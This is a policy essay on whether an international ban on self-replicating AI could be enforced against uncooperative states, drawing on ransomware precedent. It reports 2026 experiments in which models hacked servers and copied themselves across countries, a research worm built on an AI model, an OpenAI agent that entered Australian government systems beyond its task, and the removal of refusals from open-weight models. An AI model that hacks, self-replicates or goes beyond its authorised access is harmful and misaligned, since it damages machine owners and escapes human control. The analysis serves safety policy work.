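LockBit is the clearest example of what police pressure can do to a single gang. It fell from first place in Cisco Talos's annual ranking of ransomware groups in 2024 to 35th in 2025. It relaunched, but posted fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026. The police destroyed a valuable criminal brand, but most of the people who had worked under it stayed in business. Many affiliates had joined rivals such as Akira and Play and apparently saw no reason to return.

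The market has since split among more groups. Check Point counted 117 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. The ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. Some of the new groups are probably old gangs using new names to avoid sanctions or attention.

This fragmentation helps some victims, because many small groups use badly written malware and experts can recover the files without paying. Some of the newcomers also live where police can reach them. Spanish and German authorities arrested three people in an operation against a group called KillSec, including a suspected operator aged 16. But fragmentation also makes it harder to repeat what Biden tried in 2021, when he could complain to Putin about one notorious gang. A president today would have to list dozens, and many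 might have changed their names by the time anyone acted.

Established gangs have also become more careful about whom they work with. Since Endgame began, Recorded Future has seen fewer open advertisements for affiliates from well-known groups. Some now ask newcomers for a deposit of about $5,000 and delete accounts that have been inactive for as little as ten days, which makes them harder for undercover officers to infiltrate. They prefer Russian speakers because they suspect that English speakers are researchers or Western agents. These precautions slow recruitment, but they also favour people who live in Russia and its neighbours, where foreign police find it hardest to arrest them.

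## What a ban on self-replicating AI would have to reach

If police arrest a whole ransomware gang, its attacks stop, because they need people to choose victims and collect ransoms. Arresting the person who released a self-replicating AI might achieve much less, since copies already running on other computers could keep spreading on their own. Enforcing a ban would therefore depend on every state where copies are running, as well as the state where the offender lives.

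In tests during 2026, several AI models broke into computers and set up working copies of themselves there. The researchers had made the computers easy to break into, and there is no public record of an AI system spreading like this outside a laboratory.

### Developers, releasers, owners and copies

A ban could apply to the companies that develop capable models, the people who release a self-replicating copy, the owners of the machines it runs on, or the copies themselves.

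| Target | What a ban could demand | Enforcement steps that apply | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Withhold dangerous models or restrict access | Regulation at home, sanctions from abroad | The model is already public |
| People who release a copy | Not to release one | Identification, extradition, home trial, arrest abroad | The person is unknown or lives in a haven |
| Owners of the machines | Clean or disconnect them | Orders and seizures by the hosting state | The hosting state does not act |
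| Running copies | Nothing, since software cannot obey a law | Deletion | Copies multiply faster than people delete them |

Developers are the easiest to find because they announce their models. Open-weight models are the hardest for a ban to reach because anyone can download and run their trained parameters (weights). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is the decision to publish.

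Some developers may voluntarily withhold model weights. Dellinger (2026), in *The Open-Source AI Revolution Is Starting to Hit a Wall*, reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, will assign its models one of three risk levels in each of four categories, including loss of control. If a model reaches the highest level in any category, the company will keep the weights private unless further analysis shows that publishing them is safe. DeepSeek can change this policy at any time, and it cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

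Several of those models can already do part of the work. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 34 models were asked for code that would let a language model copy itself. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, but none of the 18 mostly smaller models running on local machines did. Only one request triggered a safeguard, the provider's content filter on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A company can filter requests only to models it runs itself.

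People who release a copy could escape punishment in the same ways as hackers. Dual criminality could also block extradition if only one of the two countries bans self-replicating AI. This would matter less when copies spread by breaking into computers, because hacking is a crime almost everywhere. It would matter more for someone whose copies spread only to machines that he rented or that other people volunteered.

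Most owners of infected machines would be victims unaware of the copy, so punishing them would make little sense. A ban could instead require them or their internet providers to clean or disconnect the machines, but only the state where the machines are located can enforce such an order. A few owners might be willing hosts. *Personality self replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a project that promises AI agents a network where they can run and copy themselves with no central gatekeeper. It calls Moltbunker a probable cryptocurrency scam but describes a working version as plausible within about a year. Willing hosts would resemble bulletproof hosting firms, and police could treat them the same way.

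### A breach with a known operator

Australia faced a much simpler case in 2026. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

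The agent did not copy itself, and its operator, OpenAI, disclosed the breach, though slowly. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service five days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. In all, the agent had reached four government systems.

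Once the email arrived, Australia knew who was responsible and where to find them. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the UN. OpenAI is based in a friendly country and could stop running the model.

Even so, punishing someone would be difficult. Hacking laws generally require that a person meant to gain access without permission, and it is not clear that anyone at OpenAI did. Extradition applies to people, not companies. Australia could more easily fine the company or restrict its business there, if its laws allow that. These measures work only against an operator with assets or business in the country.

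### Copies without an operator

If the agent had copied itself to computers that OpenAI did not control, Australia could still have held the company responsible, but OpenAI could no longer have shut the agent down. A copy could also keep running after its operator lost interest in it or was imprisoned. Or a model might copy itself out of a laboratory without anyone intending it to.

In that last case the police have no offender to look for, so a reward or a red notice is useless. There is nobody to extradite, try at home or arrest on holiday, or whose property the US Treasury can freeze. Bars on extraditing nationals are irrelevant, because software has no nationality. The developer might be liable for negligence, but a fine would not remove any copies. Governments could still seize machines and put pressure on the states that host them.

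Mutual legal assistance takes six months or more, which would be far too slow to contain self-replicating AI. If the number of copies doubled every five days, six months would allow for about 36 doublings, and the copies would run out of computers long before then.

*How to Count AIs* proposes connecting an AI system's acts to a person through an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. The corporation would have its own property and could sue and make contracts. This could help with agents whose owners register them, but someone releasing an illegal copy would have no reason to register it, and a copy that nobody released would have no owner to name.

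A self-replicating agent can use a leading company's model over the internet instead of carrying weights with it. *Personality self replicators* discusses agents of this kind. The company could cut off every copy that used its service, wherever it was running. Enforcement officials should worry most about agents that carry an open-weight model with them, because no company can cut them off.

### Four countries in under three hours

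As recently as 2025, AI models could not reliably replicate themselves. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the separate tasks and were improving quickly.

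In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of AI, combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each model to break into a server and set up a working model there. An attempt succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The table shows six of the ten models tested.

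| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

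The rates without refusals are probably the better guide to what a criminal could achieve, because anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, with other machines set up in the United States, Finland and India. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy then reached India. This took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's remark that crossing a border made no difference to the agent but would be a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down. Those four governments would probably help one another. If one of the four countries were a haven, the copy there would keep running even if the other three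 governments responded perfectly.

The test was easy in important ways. Each server had a single simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the models which machine to attack. The test also needed expensive graphics processors (GPUs) of the kind found in data centres. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the real world would be finding vulnerable servers with such hardware, which they did not test.

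Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In it, Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, a doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, and it is a very loose one because the researchers expect suitable machines to be scarce.

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stressed that the models had not replicated unprompted. Air and colleagues agree that they measured whether models can replicate, not whether they would do so without being told to. They cite the AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This objection matters a great deal for the risk that a model escapes by itself, but little for a ban on releasing copies, because a criminal would also instruct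 the model to replicate.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws it exploits. In 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes 15 seven-day runs of the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network included Windows and Linux computers and small internet-connected devices, all with common security flaws.

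On average the worm gained control of about 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. By reading published warnings, the worm also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Fixing flaws would therefore still help, but owners might have only days to do it.

Guan and colleagues emphasise that the worm depends on no commercial AI service, so no provider could refuse its requests or close its account. Small infected devices, however, relied on infected machines with a GPU to run the model. If police removed those machines first, the small devices would presumably lose the ability to plan attacks until they found another such machine. No single machine controlled the whole worm, so this could slow an outbreak without ending it.

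Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half. That is much slower than in Palisade's simulator, even though the researchers had given every machine a flaw to exploit. But a criminal would try to hide the worm, which the researchers deliberately did not do.

The researchers tested the worm only behind strict network controls, left technical details out of the paper, and informed the Canadian government before publishing. These precautions limit how quickly someone could copy this worm, but they don't prevent another group from building its own.

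### Small models on cheap devices

A self-replicating AI that needs a data-centre GPU can run in relatively few places, and their owners tend to monitor them. Household devices are far more numerous and often insecure. Zhou and Freeman (2026) therefore investigated whether small models could spread across household devices, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Anthropic, where both work, published the results on 12 October.

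*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main tests. In one, the researchers divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. In another, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

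Smaller models completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. One with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They estimate that a replicator running on cheap devices would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

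Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the widely used operating system Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that Anthropic's software had launched the models, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Marco Figueroa, who runs a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding security flaws, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*.

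Anthropic had already conceded much of this. In its post, it called the evaluations simplified, said one gave an upper bound on real-world success, and acknowledged that a full rogue replicator was still theoretical. Kurtzer's point about passwords is the strongest, because a worm that does not have to break in will spread faster than one that does. The Toronto worm did have to break in, which partly counters his point, but it used a GPU.

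Anthropic's own experiments also leave a gap, because no single model has yet both completed the whole process and run on the 15 TV boxes. GLM-5.2 has hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for the boxes, while models small enough to run on them could not complete the process. Palisade's results make the gap look narrower, since Qwen3.6-27B is about the size of the model on the boxes and completed a full cycle, although on a data-centre GPU.

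### No known outbreak

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that an AI system had spread by copying its own weights from one victim's computer to the next. This is only moderately reassuring, because an outbreak could go unnoticed. In OpenAI's breach in Australia, an AI agent entered government systems in June, and apparently nobody outside the company noticed until OpenAI sent its email in September. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. A small outbreak could also look like ordinary malware to whoever cleaned it up.

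A large outbreak would be easier to notice, because running a language model uses a lot of computing power and copying one moves a lot of data. So the absence of reports is decent evidence against a large outbreak but only weak evidence against a small one.

### An illustration with two regions

To gauge how much one uncooperative state would matter, suppose copies double every five days, which fits Anthropic's estimate that doubling would take days. The copies would then grow at about 14% a day (ln 2 ÷ 5 = 0.139), and their number would fall only if people removed them faster than that. By comparison, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by less than 0.1% a day during the 2010s.

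Now divide the world into a group of cooperating states and a haven that removes nothing. Let *g* be the growth rate, *h* the share of new copies that land in the haven, and *m* the rate at which the cooperating states remove copies from their own machines. With *C* copies in the cooperating states and *H* in the haven,

daily change in *C* = *g* × (1 − *h*) × (*C* + *H*) − *m* × *C*

daily change in *H* = *g* × *h* × (*C* + *H*)

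The table shows what eventually happens to the total number of copies. The removal rates are continuous, like the growth rate, so a daily rate of 50% removes about 39% of existing copies in a day. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Haven's share of new copies | Removal at 10% a day | Removal at 20% a day | Removal at 50% a day | Immediate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Doubles every 18 days | Halves every 11 days | Halves every 2 days | No copies left |
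| 5% | Doubles every 13 days | Doubles every 39 days | Doubles every 74 days | Doubles every 100 days |
| 20% | Doubles every 9 days | Doubles every 14 days | Doubles every 20 days | Doubles every 25 days |
| 50% | Doubles every 7 days | Doubles every 8 days | Doubles every 9 days | Doubles every 10 days |

Removal at 20% a day ends the outbreak if there is no haven, but with one the total keeps growing however high the removal rate in the cooperating states, because the growth rate never falls below *g* × *h*. Removal still slows growth considerably if the haven is small. If the haven's share is 5%, removal at 50% a day lengthens the doubling time from five days to 74.

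The early results could be misleading. Suppose there are initially 1,000 copies, 50 of them in the haven, and the cooperating states remove theirs at 50% a day. The total falls to about 107 in the first 16 days, which would look like success. It then rises, passing 1,000 again after about eight and a half months. By then roughly three-quarters of the copies are in the haven, although it receives only 5% of the new ones.

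In the same example, the outbreak would shrink if the haven removed just 1% of its own copies a day. If the haven received half of all new copies, it would have to remove a little over 8% a day. Persuading a small haven to do a mediocre job of enforcement could therefore achieve more than perfect enforcement everywhere else.

The model omits the limited supply of hardware. Unchecked, copies that double every five days would grow from 1,000 to about a million in 50 days, and growth would slow as suitable machines ran out. The model also omits detection at borders. If the cooperating states could recognise and block copies arriving from the haven, they could clear their own machines even while the haven's outbreak continued. Owners could also fix the flaws in machines they had cleaned, making reinfection less likely.

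Running costs may slow growth too. *On the Loose* points out that language models, unlike most software, need a lot of computing power and energy, which somebody has to pay for. On a stolen machine the owner pays, so the cost does not stop the copy directly, but a slow computer or a high electricity bill gives the owner a reason to investigate. In other ways the model is too optimistic, because it leaves out the possibility that copies might learn to hide, or to favour machines in places where nobody removes them.

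The model also assumes that copies land in the haven at random, but the person releasing them could prevent that. Russian-speaking criminals already program malware to avoid computers in their own region. If a self-replicating AI reliably did the same, no copies would run in the haven, and the cooperating states could remove them all without its help. Otherwise, the haven's citizens and companies would be among the victims, which would give their government a reason to remove copies.

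## Enforcing a ban on replicating AI against a state that will not cooperate

No treaty bans self-replicating AI, and most proposals for one do not explain how to deal with a state that refuses to take part. The main exception is a draft agreement by researchers at an American institute, which provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. But they wrote it to stop companies and governments from training very powerful new models, which takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can look for. Someone who wants to release a self-replicating AI can download an existing model instead of training one.

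### Red lines and who would enforce them

The idea of an international ban came from scientists. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, agreed on a set of "red lines", things that no AI system should do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomous replication first.

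In September 2025 two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, asking governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. There is no public sign that governments will meet that deadline.

The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but one of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Several public models arguably have that capability already, including GLM-5.2, which completed Anthropic's replication test. Its developer, Z.ai, has signed the call. A ban on releasing a replicator would be easier to apply than a ban on the capability, because it would not outlaw models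 that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The campaign's organisers expect enforcement to combine a treaty, national regulators who license and penalise developers, and an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. These measures work only in states that join. The organisers want a treaty partly to stop companies from moving to countries with laxer rules, but they propose nothing specific against a state that stays out. They cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as evidence that smaller countries can make binding rules without the largest military powers. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a country's computers can be reinfected from abroad after it clears them, whereas clearing its landmines makes its fields safer whatever other countries do.

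A year later, the same two groups joined a third in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Replication is a different problem, since a model can spread widely without becoming more capable.

Governments have started to make similar appeals. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States and China were not among them, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

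Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It did not list penalties for states that refuse to join. Russia and China both belong to the G20, so a text that every member could accept would probably not include such penalties.

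The EU's AI Act is binding law that already touches on replication. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves among the large-scale risks a model could pose. Developers who offer the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce such risks, and the European Commission can fine those who do not. The threat of a fine may influence a company with European customers, wherever it is based, but it would not deter a hacker in St Petersburg who releases a copy of somebody else's model.

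### A draft treaty backed by force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed plan for dealing with a state that refuses to cooperate. It is a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California wrote it to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

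The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would prohibit any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. To make these limits enforceable, members would move every group of AI chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. If the United States and China agreed that a site looked suspicious, the host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

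Under the draft agreement, a state that refused to join would first lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If it still pursued superintelligence, members could impose trade sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. A member could leave only after a year's notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

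The plan depends on the United States and China both wanting it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the two countries do not yet. It also depends on other states believing the threat of force, and the precedents are discouraging. The draft's commentary cites military action against Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Russia has thousands of them and a veto in the UN Security Council. The commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons under sanctions.

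A Protective Action against a state outside the treaty would also raise a legal difficulty, because only members would have promised not to treat such an action as aggression. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would find it easy to argue that a training run is one.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concedes that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own country's AI would probably be frightened enough to stop someone else's. This is plausible for superintelligence as these researchers imagine it, but much less so for a replicator that steals computing power and sends spam. No government has bombed a ransomware gang's servers in Russia, although ransomware has closed hospitals.

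### Why chip controls miss small models

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips makes sense for training. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. Real training runs below full speed, so building a prohibited model in a basement would probably take four years or more.

Running a model is much easier than training one. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. The cluster of 16 H100s that would need years to train a prohibited model could therefore run 16 copies of Qwen today without a permit. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so one of those models would just about fit in the cluster's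 1,280 gigabytes.

Training a public model to stop refusing harmful requests would also escape the controls. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text. Ten million tokens would be plenty for a small adjustment. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/6,000 of the level at which monitoring begins.

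Scher and colleagues deliberately allow people to keep using existing models, partly because a treaty that took them away would be far less popular. They say that controls on running models would be more invasive, and they want governments to act before anyone trains a model dangerous enough to need such controls. In principle, the coalition could lower its limits later, but it would then have to inspect small businesses, universities and eventually homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

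Inspectors would also struggle to find out what the machines were doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways for one country to check another's compliance. They concluded that most needed years of research and that the monitored country would have to participate to some extent. They suggested tracking every running copy of a model by keeping its weights inside a closely watched data centre, which cannot work for weights already on the internet. If a state let nobody in, other governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not unauthorised software running on a TV box.

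### What governments can still do before a release

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He bases the list on the same kind of treaty. He classes states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, since a government can change its mind, but considers the release of a dangerous model that can spread by itself almost impossible to reverse.

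For replicators, this difference in reversibility matters more than the size of the haven. Before anyone releases a model's weights, only states with enough chips to train one can cause trouble. Barnett puts that number at 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a leading model. After the release, running the model takes only a few chips, which nearly every country has. Even a government that wanted to recall a model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

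He recommends that governments take precautions now, such as keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries, requiring new chips to report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He thinks a few refusing states might be manageable as long as they do not have too many untracked chips.

These precautions would also help a little against replicators. A large model needs good hardware, so a haven with few suitable chips could hold few copies, which would reduce the haven's share in the two-region illustration. The effect would be greatest for capable models, which are probably the ones people should worry about most, and weakest for models that can run on phones or TV boxes, because nearly every country already has plenty of those devices.

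The protection would also weaken over time. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. A model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take 10^22 after a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, or just over one year at the fastest. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research too. But researchers can move, and *The Closing Window* warns that some might go to states that refuse to cooperate. Such a state would be a safe haven for people who had broken no law in the country where they worked.

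Some replicators might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, and these would not justify a desperate response. For one that could do such harm, Barnett mentions a 2025 study of extreme countermeasures by RAND, an American research organisation. They include disabling electronics over a wide area with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

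Such measures would not need the haven's permission, but they would harm hospitals, water systems and everyone else who depends on electronics. Setting off an electromagnetic pulse over another country would also look much like an act of war. Cooperating states could instead cut their own network connections to the haven. That would slow reinfection but would isolate millions of people who had nothing to do with the outbreak, and copies could still get out through a third country or on a laptop.

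### Whether self-interest would make force unnecessary

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about states that refuse to cooperate. They argue that a race to build superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone involved that governments that understood the danger would choose not to race. An agreement would then rarely need enforcing.

They compare the situation to a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate but only if the other does. In their example, two states each gain 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Then

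value of holding back = 10*p*

value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when *p* is more than one in nine (about 11%). Imperfect inspections would therefore be enough if they convinced each side that the other was fairly likely to be honest.

The result depends on a state expecting to gain little by racing alone. Suppose its leaders think the danger is exaggerated and value a solo victory at 12 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 1 + 11*p*, which is more than 10*p* whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed, which in their sense excludes governments that doubt the danger, but those are the governments a ban would have to deal with.

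The argument also applies poorly to small models. Its two proponents expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spreading through the whole economy. They are hopeful about superintelligence only because it would require enormous, visible data centres that a country could do without. A replicator built on an ordinary public model doesn't need such data centres, so their pessimism about AI in general applies to it.

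Another weakness of the game is that its players are states. A Russian hacker who releases a replicator doesn't decide based on what is good for Russia. Even if his government agrees that replicators are bad for everyone, it would still have to spend money and police time finding him.

### Relying on existing law

Some lawyers would rather start from existing international law. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to technology executives' warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Barack Obama.

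The most relevant existing rule is due diligence, but governments dispute its status. An article in Just Security argues that states may have a duty to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The article qualifies this claim with "arguably", and a state that refuses to cooperate would certainly cite that qualification to dispute the duty.

In an earlier note for the *Yale Law Journal*, Beatrice Walton looked at cyberattacks too minor to count as a use of force or as unlawful intervention. She proposed making states liable for failing to prevent and redress harm that crosses their borders. Such liability would suit a replicator, which might cause a small loss to each of many owners. If cleaning a machine costs $200, a million machines would add up to a claim of $200 million against the state that let the copies spread.

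Unlike the MIRI draft, an approach based on harm applies regardless of how large the model is or how many chips it uses, and it needs no new treaty. But the victims would have to show that the copies came from the state's territory, which could be very hard after a few generations of copying between countries. They would also need a court that could hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a government that refuses to remove the copies from its computers is unlikely to accept it. Even a successful claim would take years, so the approach would mainly serve to make governments more careful beforehand.

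The table compares what each approach has to assume.

| Approach | Detection | Chips | Political will | Small copied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Inspectors and spies can find large clusters | Scarce and traceable | The US and China agree and would use force | Mostly outside it |
| Self-interest (Katzke and Futerman) | Rivals can see big data centres | The project needs a huge number | Leaders accept the danger | Outside it |
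| Early precautions (Barnett) | Governments track chips before they spread | Production stays concentrated | Governments act before they are certain | Helped mainly before release |
| Existing law | Victims can trace the harm to a state | No assumption | The state accepts a duty, or others penalise a breach | Covered, after the harm |

### Whether a haven would tolerate a replicator

Russia tolerates many ransomware gangs because they leave Russians alone. A replicating AI that looked for any vulnerable computer, including those in Russia, would break this bargain, and Russian police would have the same reason to act against it as they have against hackers who rob Russians.

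Russia could delete the copies of a replicating AI on its own machines and still refuse to extradite or try the person responsible. Deleting the copies matters most for containing an outbreak, so other countries could probably tolerate a state that did this but sheltered the offender, unless he released another program.

The person releasing a replicator could also try to preserve the bargain by making it avoid Russian computers, as ransomware developers do, but that rule might not last. If each new copy had a 99% chance of keeping the rule, only half of the lines of descent would still have it after 69 generations (0.99^69 = 0.50), or about 11 months with a new generation every five days. It could happen sooner, because copies that lost the rule would have more computers to spread to and would multiply faster.

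These numbers are invented, and the assumption of 99% may be too low. A check written in ordinary code is copied exactly with the rest of the program, and could survive for thousands of generations. The risk is that a model might lose the check when it rewrites its own tools to suit each new machine. People can also remove the check. The second version of Conficker no longer checked for Ukrainian keyboards, and a criminal in another country could take a replicator that spared Russia and release it without the exemption.

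Some governments would have little to fear. North Korea, for example, has few computers connected to the internet, so it would be a poor place for copies of the AI to run and would hardly matter as a hosting state. But it already employs hackers to steal, and it might shelter or employ the people who released the copies.

A replicator might also be useful to an intelligence service, as the GameOver Zeus botnet probably was, especially if it repeatedly got into foreign ministries' networks. But intelligence services generally want to control their tools. A program that spreads without instructions is likely to attract attention, and its owner might be unable to keep it out of their own side's networks.

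Doubt about the danger seems a more likely reason for refusal than any of these. Every successful test so far has taken place in a laboratory, and critics have accused Anthropic of using its experiments for marketing. A Russian or Indian official could also reasonably ask who benefits from a ban. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto, while every other country gave up control of its large chip clusters. A government might reject that arrangement even if it accepted all the researchers' claims about the risks.

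A state that is unable to cooperate would be easier to deal with than one that refuses. A poor country may have millions of insecure devices and only a handful of specialists, and its government would probably welcome help with removing copies of the AI. Rich countries would spend much less on this help than on repeatedly cleaning up infections at home.

Even a state that eventually cooperates may do so too late. Russia arrested members of REvil seven months after Biden raised ransomware with Putin in Geneva. Such a delay in a cybercrime case means more victims, but the number of gangs does not grow rapidly in the meantime. If copies of a replicating AI double every five days and there are enough suitable machines, two months of inaction would allow 12 doublings, a 4,096-fold increase. If a government waited until its own companies complained, changing its policy might no longer solve the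 problem.

### If somebody will release one anyway

In *On the Loose*, the American policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI systems that no human controls will inevitably arrive. He reports that people he has met, some with considerable resources, told him they intend to release such systems on purpose. Other systems might escape from a company during training or testing. He does not expect a ban on open-weight models to prevent this, and suggests that people may need more of these models to defend themselves.

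Barnett takes nearly the opposite view of open weights, because nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. The disagreement is partly about who gains more from a capable public model. A defender can use it to find and fix flaws in his own systems, but he has to fix most of them, while a worm can get in through just one. When the public model is small, defenders have an advantage because companies can protect their customers with more powerful private models, though this does little for people whose devices no longer get updates, such as the owner of a $55 TV box.

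Ball also objects to a complete ban on independent AI agents, comparing it with the war on drugs. Agents need money for computing power, and he fears a ban would lead some to turn to crime when they might have earned that money honestly. He would give every agent a permanent identity, linked to its human owner if it has one. Governments could then freeze the assets of agents that broke the law and exclude those agents from legitimate business.

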